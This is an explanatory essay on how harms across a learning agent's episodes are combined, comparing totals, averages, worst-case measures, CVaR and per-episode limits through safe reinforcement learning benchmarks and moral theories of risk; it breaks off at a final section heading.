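# Combining Harms Across Episodes: Moral Uncertainty and the Choice of Objective for Learning Agents

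## Learning agents, episodes and the rules for combining harms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots and answer questions. Many of these agents work in separate runs, called episodes, such as one game, one trip through a warehouse or one conversation. The situation resets after each episode.

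An agent may go through thousands of episodes and do harm in some of them. Whoever trains or judges it needs an aggregation rule, which turns the harms of many episodes into one number or verdict. Designers can add the harms up, average them, look only at the worst episode, or set a limit that each episode must respect. The choice involves moral judgments. Adding harms up treats eight injuries in one episode as no worse than one injury in each of eight episodes. Under a strict limit for each episode, good episodes can't make up for a bad one. Moral theories disagree on both points, and designers are often unsure which theory is right.

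### Policy, reward and return

At every step of an episode, the agent receives information about its situation and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds with new information and a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy can involve chance, so that the agent turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, for example. Training changes these probabilities so that actions with good results become more frequent.

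The sum of the rewards in one episode is the return. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for handing over a parcel and loses one point for every minute on the way. A six-minute trip has a return of 4. If a blocked lift stretches the trip to sixteen minutes, the return is −6. Because the same policy can produce either result, designers normally score it by its expected return. They multiply each possible return by its probability and add the results. With a one-in-ten chance of a blocked lift, the robot's expected return is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3. Nobody knows such probabilities exactly in practice, so learning algorithms estimate the expected return by averaging over many episodes.

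*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this objective as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the standard rule of decision theory for choosing among gambles. An agent trained in the usual way therefore has an aggregation rule built in, even if no one has discussed which rule to use. If each harmful act reduces its reward by 10 points, only the average number of such acts affects its score, and enough reward elsewhere can offset any number of them.

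The overview's definition of the return also includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Discounting keeps sums finite in tasks without an end and pushes the agent to reach its goal quickly. If it is applied to harms with a factor of 0.99, an injury a hundred steps into the episode counts for about 0.37 of an injury at the start, which is hard to defend on any moral view. From here on, every harm counts in full, whenever it occurs in the episode.

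### From steps to episodes, and from episodes to a verdict

Designers who care about harm often measure it separately from the reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which a cost function assigns each step a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when the agent commits a violation (one instance of a forbidden or harmful act) and 0 otherwise.

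Combining harms takes two steps. The designers must first reduce everything that happened within each episode to one figure. They can add up the violations, record only whether any violation occurred, or check each moment separately against a threshold, as a speed limit does. A robot that knocks into people eight times on one trip scores 8 on the first method and 1 on the second, and it may pass the third if each knock was gentle enough. The designers must then decide how to combine the figures $V_1, V_2, \dots, V_N$ from all $N$ episodes. Here $V_i$ is the number of violations in episode $i$.

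When badness grows faster than the number of violations, the order of calculation matters. Suppose designers think that clustering, the concentration of a given number of harms in few episodes, makes things worse, so they square the violations. An agent with nine clean episodes and one episode with eight violations averages 0.8 violations per episode. Its badness is 0.64 if the designers average first and then square, but 6.4 if they square within each episode and then average. An agent with exactly one violation in every episode scores 1 either way, so it ranks as worse than the first agent under one order and better under the other. The two orders give the same result when badness is strictly proportional to the number of violations. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use the field's names for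 them, which are scalarised expected returns when the averaging comes first and expected scalarised returns when each episode is judged first. Averaging first permits offsetting, in which good conduct in one place cancels harm in another, and in their experiment agents with similar averages differed clearly episode by episode.

### Three agents and six rules

The common rules disagree even in a small example. Agent A runs 10 episodes and commits one violation in each. Agent B also runs 10 episodes, but commits eight violations in one of them and none in the other nine. Agent C runs 100 episodes and commits one violation in each of 20 and none in the other 80.

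| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $\sum_i V_i$ | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i V_i$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | $\max_i V_i$ | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Share of episodes with any violation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[V_i \ge 1]$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | mean of the $\lceil 0.1N \rceil$ largest $V_i$ | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Per-episode limit of one | $V_i \le 1$ for every $i$ | met | broken | met |

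(The symbol $\mathbf{1}[V_i \ge 1]$ stands for 1 if the episode contains a violation and for 0 if it does not; the half-brackets round up to a whole number of episodes.)

B is the best agent by the total and C by the mean, while A and C tie on the maximum. If all the agents had run the same number of episodes, the total and the mean would rank them identically, since the total is the mean multiplied by $N$. The rankings differ here because C ran ten times as many episodes as the others. A and B ran equally many, and B does better than A on the total, the mean and the share of episodes with any violation, but worse on the rules that depend on the worst episodes.

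All these figures depend partly on luck, because they describe only the runs that happened. B's maximum comes from a single episode, so another ten runs might have been clean or might have contained two disasters. The maximum also cannot fall as episodes accumulate, which puts agents with long records, like C, at a disadvantage. Besides harm, designers want to know how well an agent does its task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) scores each policy on its return as well as its costs, because a policy can reduce its costs by no longer doing the task. An agent D that stood still for a hundred episodes would beat A, B and C on the first five rows of the table and would also meet the per-episode limit.

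The fifth row needs more explanation than the others. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average harm in a stated worst share of episodes. It comes from finance, where *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) treats it as a tool for managing portfolios. The designers choose the share, written $\alpha$, and for the random number $V$ of violations in an episode the exact definition is

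$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(V) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_V^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

The term $F_V^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest number such that at least a share $u$ of episodes have that many violations or fewer. The formula averages the violation counts of the share $\alpha$ of episodes with the most violations. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there are 100 episodes, it gives the mean count for the ten worst.

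The integral is needed because violations are whole numbers and many episodes tie. A simpler method would find the threshold at which the worst share begins and average all episodes at or above it. This works when harms vary continuously, but it gives the wrong answer for the worst 30 per cent of agent C's episodes. Eighty of the hundred episodes have no violations, so the threshold is zero, every episode is at or above it, and the method returns C's plain mean of 0.2. The worst thirty episodes contain 20 violations, so their average is about 0.67, which is the value the integral gives.

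At $\alpha = 1$, the "worst share" is all the episodes and CVaR equals the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst case. Agent A scores 1 at every $\alpha$. Agent B scores 8 on its worst tenth of episodes, 4 on its worst fifth and 1.6 on its worst half. It matches A at $\alpha = 0.8$ and does better only when $\alpha$ is higher. Because the formula doesn't determine $\alpha$, ranking the two agents by CVaR requires a judgment about how much bad episodes should dominate.

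### Limits on the average and limits on each episode

Designers also use these quantities as constraints, requiring the agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping harm within bounds. An expected-cost constraint limits the average harm per episode, $\mathbb{E}[V] \le d$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation and $d$ is the permitted amount. A per-episode limit applies to each episode separately. Its strictest form, which Wachi and colleagues call "almost sure", requires harm to stay within the limit with probability one, $\mathbb{P}(V \le d) = 1$. A chance constraint is looser and allows a stated small probability that an episode exceeds the limit.

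When $d$ is one violation, all three agents in the example meet the limit on the average, even though B has an episode with eight violations.

The expected-cost constraint is appealing partly because it is computationally convenient. An average of costs has the same mathematical form as an average of rewards, so the designers can subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward, adjust the penalty until the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise train as usual. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) still describe the constraint as a common approach. But they object that many requirements in robotics take a different form, such as keeping the probability of a collision during an episode below some threshold, and that limiting the average cost is not equivalent to this.

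The share of episodes with any violation can never exceed the mean number of violations per episode, because every episode that counts towards the share adds at least one violation to the sum. In the example, the share and the mean are 1 and 1 for A, 0.1 and 0.8 for B, and 0.2 and 0.2 for C. A designer who holds the mean below 0.05 therefore also ensures that at most one episode in twenty contains a violation. A cap on the share does not limit the mean in the same way, because it leaves open how many violations each bad episode contains.

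*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) contains a toy problem that shows the difference between limiting the damage in each episode and limiting the expected damage. At each step the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or right, which ends the accumulation of both. Under a per-episode limit of five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every episode has a damage of five. Under a limit of $c$ on the expected damage, the paper's solution goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step, which is 5/6 when $c$ is five. The average damage and average reward are again five, but the damage now varies between episodes: one in six has none, about a third exceed five units, and about 13 per cent exceed ten. The policy that always goes left five times also satisfies the limit on expected damage. That limit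 therefore allows both policies, and other factors determine which one training produces.

### What the moral theories seem to recommend

Each main position in this debate seems to fit naturally with a particular aggregation rule. The pairings below are first impressions and must be tested against cases before anyone relies on them.

Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. Utilitarianism, the best known of them, measures this by adding up the welfare of everyone affected. Naser (2025), in *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning*, calls consequentialism the most straightforward tradition to implement, since machine learning already optimises outcomes. The matching rule for combining harms appears to be the total, or the mean where the number of episodes is fixed. If all violations are equally bad, this rule ranks B's eight as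 better than A's ten, even though B's all fell in one episode. But consequentialists can also use bounded or weighted sums. Naser motivates these with the utility monster, an imaginary being that gains so much from whatever it receives that simple summing would justify sacrificing many people to it. Someone who weights clustered harms more heavily, as in the squaring example above, is still a consequentialist and prefers A. A consequentialist would also count the good the agents did, and C may have done ten times as much as A.

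On deontological theories, some acts are wrong whatever good they would bring about. Naser translates this computationally into inviolable constraints in place of weighted sums, which suggests a per-episode limit. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, support this pairing by noting that goodness and badness come in degrees, while rightness and wrongness do not. A limit fits rightness and wrongness because an episode either stays within it or does not, whereas a mean varies by degree. It is less clear what the limit should be. A duty not to kill does not permit one killing per episode, but all three agents fail at a limit of zero, so the rule no longer helps anyone choose among them. Naser also mentions prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty conflicts with them, and a softer rule may be enough for these.

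Risk-averse rules concern how to value a gamble. A risk-neutral person values it at its expected value, and so regards four certain injuries and a fair coin toss between none and eight as equally bad. A risk-averse person finds the coin toss worse because they give more weight to its bad outcome. CVaR seems a natural way to express this attitude. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) applies it to the returns of walking robots, and labels an $\alpha$ near 1 risk neutral and an $\alpha$ near 0 risk averse. According to *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), using CVaR should produce a policy less prone to catastrophic outcomes than the standard objective would. At the risk-averse extreme, the rule becomes the maximum, and it then resembles the political philosophy of John Rawls, which Naser renders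 as maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. The resemblance is limited because Rawls was concerned with people, and an agent's worst episode is not a person. Risk aversion also does not determine what counts as a harm, so it can be combined with either of the other two positions.

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral theory is right, rather than being unsure of the facts. Designers could know the complete records of A and B, and the exact probabilities behind them, and still not know which agent is better. "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel and colleagues that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, puts an agent in a similar position. The agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and the agent can ask a companion which is right before acting. If the odds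 are even, the wrong act earns nothing and asking carries no penalty, the expected reward is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the agent asks. The example treats the right answer as a fact the agent can learn by asking, but designers who are unsure about an aggregation rule have nobody who can tell them the answer. It does show that the agent's choice can depend heavily on the reward values, since without the companion it would kill, only because the reward for being right about killing is set three times as high.

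Philosophers describe such a situation using credences and choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, between 0 and 1, and choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours an option. There are several procedures for combining the two. Moral uncertainty has no aggregation rule of its own, but at first sight it seems to support a mixed rule, such as choosing the agent with the lowest mean among those that respect a per-episode limit. With a limit of one violation, that rule selects C. A designer who is undecided only between the mean and the maximum can be comfortable with this choice, since C has the lowest mean and shares the lowest maximum. If C were not available, B would have the lower mean (0.8 against 1) and A the lower maximum (1 against 8), and the designer would have to say whether these two margins can be compared at all.

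## Total or average harm: how Safety Gym counts accidents

In the three-agent example, the total and the mean favoured different agents because one agent had run ten times as many episodes as the others. Researchers who test learning algorithms face the same difficulty, since an agent may run thousands of episodes before training ends. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring how well agents avoid accidents, both while they learn and afterwards. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

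### Tasks and measures

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins are in its way, and the layout changes with every episode. Eighteen environments contain such obstacles, and another nine have none so that researchers can check whether an agent can do the task at all.

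Each unsafe step counts as one violation, so a robot that stays in a danger zone for twenty steps commits twenty violations. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a limit of 25 expected violations per episode. The Point and Car robots trained for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and the Doggo robot trained for ten times as long. A Point or Car agent that averaged 25 violations per episode would have committed 250,000 during training and still met the limit.

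Ray and colleagues report two measures of harm. One is the average number of violations per episode at the end of training. The other is the cost rate, which covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{all violations during training}}{\text{all steps during training}} .$$

With 1,000 steps per episode, the limit of 25 corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the rate instead of the plain total because it is easier to interpret and allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. The paper concedes that a much longer run could "average away" harm from its early episodes.

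### How the algorithms compared

The table shows results averaged over the 18 environments and scaled so that PPO's results equal 1. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms that ignored violations in these tests. Their Lagrangian versions enforce the limit with an adjustable penalty. CPO calculates a new penalty at every update.

| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate |
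|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian algorithms almost met the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. TRPO-Lagrangian finished closer to the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate, so which is safer depends on the measure. With three runs per environment, differences this small may be chance. CPO's results on Doggo show a clearer difference between the measures. Its final excess over the limit was 1.065 times that of PPO, which ignores violations, but it did less harm during training, with a cost rate 0.878 times PPO's.

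These results are now dated. Safety-Gymnasium extended the benchmark in 2023 with more robots and tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt similar tasks to run on graphics processors, so they could train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat every run ten times. They kept the limit of 25 and tested ordinary PPO and seven algorithms that take costs into account, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Ordinary PPO met the limit in three of the 24 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 23 and exceeded it by 0.3 in the other, but had the best return of any safe agent in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit, met it in 17 and had the best safe return in eight.

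Such rankings depend on tuning. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one general setting of PPO-Lagrangian, its return on a box-pushing task rose from about 25 to 81, while its safety cost stayed almost the same.

### Harm while learning

An agent with a good final average may have done a lot of harm earlier in training. In the Safety Gym experiments of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO broke the limit repeatedly, especially early on. Yet many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the finished policy, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker observe in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). The costs in *SB-TRPO* (2025) are averages over the past 50 episodes, so they exclude older accidents.

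Tomilin and colleagues followed four algorithms throughout training. In one task, a two-legged robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four algorithms met the cost limit of 25 at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, but over all of training it had exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average. The fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit but barely learned to move, with a return of 228 against 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. The average excess counts only cost above the limit, so an agent with a cost of 24 in every episode would score zero. Ray and colleagues had argued against such measures because, in their view, equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk.

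An invented example shows how far the final average and the total can diverge. Agent E commits 100 violations in each of its first 5,000 training episodes and 20 in each of the last 5,000. Agent F commits 30 in each of its 10,000 episodes. E finishes below the limit of 25 and F above it, so E ranks higher under the comparison rule that Ray and colleagues use, which places any agent that meets the limit above any agent that breaks it. But E has committed 600,000 violations during training and F 300,000. If both agents are then deployed and continue at their final rates, E commits ten fewer violations per episode, and their totals become equal after another 30,000 episodes.

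Someone choosing which of these two trained agents to use cannot undo the harm of their training, and so should compare only their final averages, 20 and 30. Someone choosing an algorithm for the next robot should also count the harm of training, and needs to estimate how long the robot will be in use.

The choice between total and average harm matters morally only if the accidents are real, since a robot that crashes in a simulator hurts nobody. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world because tasks such as dealing with people would be hard to simulate.

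Some tasks also allow an agent to learn without accidents. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter checked before each action whether a simulated car would still be able to stop safely afterwards, and overrode the action if not. In two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, the car committed no violations while it learned, and its final return was at least as high as that of agents without a filter. The count excludes the filter's own earlier training. The method also relies on a stationary car being safe, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

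### Every harm counts, and so does the benefit

The consequentialist argument for using the total is that an injury is bad because of what it does to the injured person. The harm to her is the same whether the robot was in its tenth episode or its ten-thousandth, and whether or not its owner called the episode training. Equal injuries therefore count equally whenever they happen, and two are twice as bad as one.

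The final step is disputable. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total cost, one of which stays in a forbidden zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They consider the longer intrusion more harmful. Someone who agrees with them will not simply add up violations, but still has no reason to leave out those that happened in training.

However, if the only goal is to minimise total harm, then absurdly, no working agent can do better than one that stands still, like agent D. Something close to this happened in the hardest version of a CRAX task in which a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. Four of the algorithms produced agents with costs between 1.1 and 1.6 and returns of 0.0, while ordinary PPO earned a return of 15.6 at a cost of 135.9.

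Consequentialists avoid the problem by counting benefits too, including any harm that the agent prevents. The quantity to maximise is then

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (B_i - hV_i),$$

where $B_i$ is the benefit of episode $i$ and $h$ is the badness of one violation in the same units. Suppose a delivery is worth 5 and a violation counts as 10. An agent with 0.2 violations per trip gains 5 − 2 = 3 on average and should run. With 0.6 violations per trip it loses 1 on average and should stay in the cupboard.

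The verdict now depends heavily on $h$. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties because designers cannot tell before training what behaviour a given penalty will produce. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The CRAX results support this objection. The PPOCost algorithm subtracts cost from reward at the same rate in every task, yet at the highest difficulty its agents ended with a cost of 1.5 in the speed-limit task and 418 in the box-pushing task. A consequentialist could defend a weight that permits more harm where the benefit is greater, but only if someone chose that weight for moral reasons. The benchmark's weight of 1 relates two arbitrary scales.

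Ray and colleagues prefer a limit because they think safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. This is plausible for speed or distance from a hazard. It is much less plausible if each violation is an injury, because 24 injuries are worse than none, yet both satisfy a limit of 25.

### How an average falls while the harm remains

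Average harm per episode can fall without anyone being better off. Agent C from the earlier example committed 20 violations in 100 episodes, an average of 0.2. If its owner runs it for another 900 episodes in an empty building, the average drops to 0.02. C would then meet a limit of 0.05, although it has injured as many people as before.

Extra episodes can lower the average even when they include violations. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in each of its first 2,000 episodes and 10 in each of the next 8,000. Its average is 28 per episode, above Safety Gym's limit. Another 8,000 episodes with 10 violations each bring the average down to 20, while the total rises from 280,000 to 360,000. Ray and colleagues avoided this effect in their comparisons by giving every algorithm the same number of steps on a given robot.

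Designers can also lower the average by changing what they call an episode. If they divide a 1,000-step trip with ten violations into ten 100-step episodes, the average per episode falls from ten to one, even though the robot moves as it did before.

Dividing by steps removes that loophole, but the two averages can rank agents differently when harm ends an episode early. Suppose agent G crashes after 100 steps in every episode, which ends the episode, while agent H completes all 1,000 steps but bumps into something five times.

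| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 1 | 5 |
| Violations per step | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Violations in 100 episodes | 100 | 500 |
| Violations in 100,000 steps | 1,000 | 500 |

G looks better per episode partly because its crashes leave it no time for further violations. It also never finishes a trip.

Episodes often end early. For one of the comparison agents in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, each episode ended at the first violation, so the average number of violations per episode could not exceed one, whether the agent crashed after ten steps or a thousand. In Safety Gym the two averages always agree because all episodes are equally long. In CRAX, several robots end the episode by falling over, so a low cost per episode may come from careful walking or from an early fall. In one walking task, the designers addressed this by adding a cost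 for falling.

### Episodes are not people

Philosophers have long argued about totals and averages in population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the most of whatever makes life worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains the best-known objection, from Derek Parfit. It is that the total view makes a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Kitcher's *Parfit's Puzzle* pairs this with an objection to the average view, on which a world of one or two extremely happy people can be better than a world of billions who are slightly less happy. The average view also has a counterpart to the prolonged training run, because if everyone alive is in torment, adding people in slightly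 milder torment raises the average.

The objection to the total does not apply to episodes. With benefits included, 10,000 deliveries worth 1 each count as better than 100 deliveries worth 50 each, because their total is 10,000 rather than 5,000. Few people would find that repugnant, since a delivery takes up only a small part of anyone's life.

The argument for the average does not carry over to episodes either. The average view is attractive because it is about how well people's lives go, and each person has one life. Episodes do not correspond to people. One resident may be injured in ten episodes, or ten residents in a single episode, and an extra delivery trip does not bring anyone into existence. Suppose agent C's 20 injuries all happened to people in a building with 50 residents. The average is 0.4 injuries per resident, and 900 trips through an empty building do not change it. As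 long as the residents stay the same, this average is the total divided by 50, so the total view and the average view rank agents identically, and neither gives any reason to divide by episodes.

### When an average is the right target

Total and mean harm rank the options the same way if every option involves the same number of episodes. A hospital that needs 500 deliveries a day, whichever robot it buys, can therefore compare violations per delivery without knowing how many years the robots will last. It can also estimate that rate from a limited test, provided the test deliveries resemble the real ones. Tomilin and colleagues used 128 episodes to evaluate each finished policy.

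The average is unreliable when the choice of policy changes the number of runs. Suppose one robot causes 0.1 violations per trip and is so cheap that its owner uses it for 1,000 trips, while a more expensive robot causes 0.15 per trip and makes 400 trips. The cheap robot is safer per trip but causes 100 violations in total, compared with 60 for the expensive one. If a delivery is worth 5 and a violation counts as 10, the extra trips justify the extra harm, because the cheap robot's net benefit is 4,000 and the expensive one's is 1,400. If a violation counts as 100, both robots do more harm than good, and the cheap one is worse, at −5,000 against −4,000, because it makes more trips.

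## Risk neutrality and risk aversion: one rescue or a thousand

The comparison of the two delivery robots multiplied average injury rates by numbers of trips, as if the actual rates were certain to match the averages. Over hundreds of trips, they usually come close. But when an agent makes a single decision with lives at stake, the outcome can be far from the average, and people disagree about how much that should count. As Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the answer depends on whom the agent acts for.

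### A rescue centre and a car

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre must send a team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre takes it. Thoma expects many people to prefer the certain rescue, even on reflection, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She then lowers the chance of success to 34 per cent. The gamble still has the higher average, at 1.02 lives, but it now fails about two times in three.

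Her other case involves a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that it kills this person. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in a car approaching from behind. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, to rule out the possibility of two deaths.

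Experiments confirm that people are often risk averse, at least about money. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites lottery experiments in which 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk averse and 13 to 29 per cent were risk neutral. Choices about lives are less stable. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* describes a well-known experiment in which a large majority preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When the experimenters described the same outcomes as deaths, a large majority preferred the gamble. Thoma's rescue case may be open to the same effect. If four people are in danger, the safe option means three certain deaths, and the gamble means an even chance of one death or four.

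In the car case, changing lanes also endangers two people who would otherwise be safe, and someone might object to that without being risk averse. Thoma stipulates that all other morally relevant factors are equal, but it is hard to set those factors aside when consulting one's intuitions. Whether a prohibition on killing extends to a 0.1 per cent risk of killing is a separate question.

### Why an expected sum makes an agent risk neutral

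The usual training objective, the expected return, is an average over possible outcomes. An agent that maximises it is risk neutral, meaning it values two options with the same average equally, however widely their results vary. If each life saved earns one point, a 50 per cent chance of three points is worth as much as 1.5 points for certain.

Designers can make such an agent more cautious by changing the rewards. If saving three people earns less than twice as much as saving one, the rescue centre refuses the gamble at 50 per cent. If the penalty for a crash is the square of the number of deaths, the car stays in its lane, because 0.003 × 1 is less than 0.001 × 4. But two deaths in one crash then count four times as much as one, while Thoma's cases assume that every life has the same value. She calls caution that remains when every life counts equally "pure" risk aversion, and an agent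 that maximises an expected sum of lives cannot show it.

Some economists would object that utilities are numbers that describe a person's choices, not measurements of how good the outcomes are. On that reading, a curved scale represents caution and implies nothing about the worth of a life. *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2016) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that its best-known rival can. This is of limited help to designers, who have to choose the curve before training and need a reason for its shape.

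### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

That rival is the theory of the philosopher Lara Buchak, which separates the attitude to risk from the value of the outcomes. As Buchak (2017) explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, one can value a gamble by starting with its worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and then adding each possible improvement. A risk-neutral person weights an improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak lets people apply a function $r$ to this probability first. If the outcomes run from worst to best, with values $u_1 \le \dots \le u_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the risk-weighted value is

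$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(p_i + \dots + p_n)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}) .$$

The function $r$ must never decrease and must satisfy $r(0)=0$ and $r(1)=1$. With $r(p)=p$, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. With $r(p)=p^2$, one of Buchak's illustrations, an improvement with probability $1/2$ gets only a quarter of its full weight.

For the rescue centre, the worst outcome of the gamble is that nobody survives, and success improves on that by three lives. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, squaring it gives the gamble a value of 0 + 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the value of saving one life for certain. At 34 per cent, the value is about 0.35. A centre with this attitude to risk would gamble only if the chance of success were above about 58 per cent.

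The same attitude does not keep the car in its lane. If each death counts as −1, the two values are

$$\text{stay: } -1 + 0.997^2 \times 1 \approx -0.0060, \qquad \text{change: } -2 + 0.999^2 \times 2 \approx -0.0040 .$$

Changing lanes still comes out better, as it does for a risk-neutral car.

If $p$ is the chance that a gamble reaches some level, then $p^2$ is the chance that two independent tries both reach it. The squared weight therefore values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two tries. Two rescue attempts both succeed only a quarter of the time, which greatly reduces the value of the gamble. On the road, two tries are almost exactly twice as likely as one to include a death. This is true of both dangers, so their order stays the same.

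Raising the exponent is a poor remedy. The car would stay in its lane only with an exponent above about 480, and a rescue centre using that exponent would refuse even a 99 per cent chance of saving three people. The function $r(p) = 1-\sqrt{1-p}$ works better because it gives much more weight to rare disasters. Staying is then worth about −0.055 and changing lanes −0.063, while the rescue gamble at 50 per cent is worth 0.88, so the agent makes the cautious choice in both cases. If the worst share is a tenth, CVaR favours the certain rescue but also the lane change, as the squared weight does. It favours staying only if the worst share is below 0.2 per cent. Designers who want an agent to share both of Thoma's intuitions must therefore decide how heavily very rare outcomes should count, because specifying risk aversion alone is not enough.

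### The same choice a thousand times

Now suppose a designer must choose one policy for 1,000 rescues. Each rescue is an episode, and success in one doesn't affect the others. The gamble with a 50 per cent chance of success saves 1,500 people on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 47. The certain option saves 1,000, which is more than ten standard deviations below the gamble's average.

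| Chance of success | Rescues | Saved for certain | Average saved by gambling | Standard deviation | Chance that gambling saves fewer | Value with squared weight on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 150 | 15 | 0.04% | 142 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 47 | almost none | 1,473 |
| 34% | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 66% | 0.35 |
| 34% | 100 | 100 | 102 | 14 | 46% | 94 |
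| 34% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 45 | 33% | 995 |

The average advantage of gambling grows in proportion to the number of rescues, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so 100 times as many rescues multiply the advantage by 100 and the standard deviation by 10. Thoma repeats the 50 per cent rescue 100 times and finds it unreasonable to insist on the certain option. She reaches the same verdict about 100,000 lane choices. Staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of killing more than 250.

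She does not repeat the 34 per cent gamble, for which the argument is much weaker. After 1,000 rescues, gambling still does worse one time in three, and the chance of doing worse falls to 5 per cent only after about 14,000. "Many" episodes can therefore mean a hundred or many thousands, depending on how large the average advantage is compared with the spread of outcomes.

Under Buchak's rule, as with squared violations, the verdict depends on whether the designer judges each episode or the total. A designer who applies the squared weight to each rescue separately and adds up the results values 1,000 gambles at 750 and refuses them. A designer who applies it to the total number of lives saved values them at 1,473 and accepts. If the designer judges the total, three rescues are enough to make the gamble attractive when the chance of success is 50 per cent, but it takes about 1,600 when the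 chance is 34 per cent.

Repeating the gamble cannot persuade someone who looks only at the worst possible total, because all thousand gambles might fail. Zhao's version of the argument also excludes extremely risk-averse people, such as the few who would rather lose five dollars for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing ten.

### Acting for a user or for everyone

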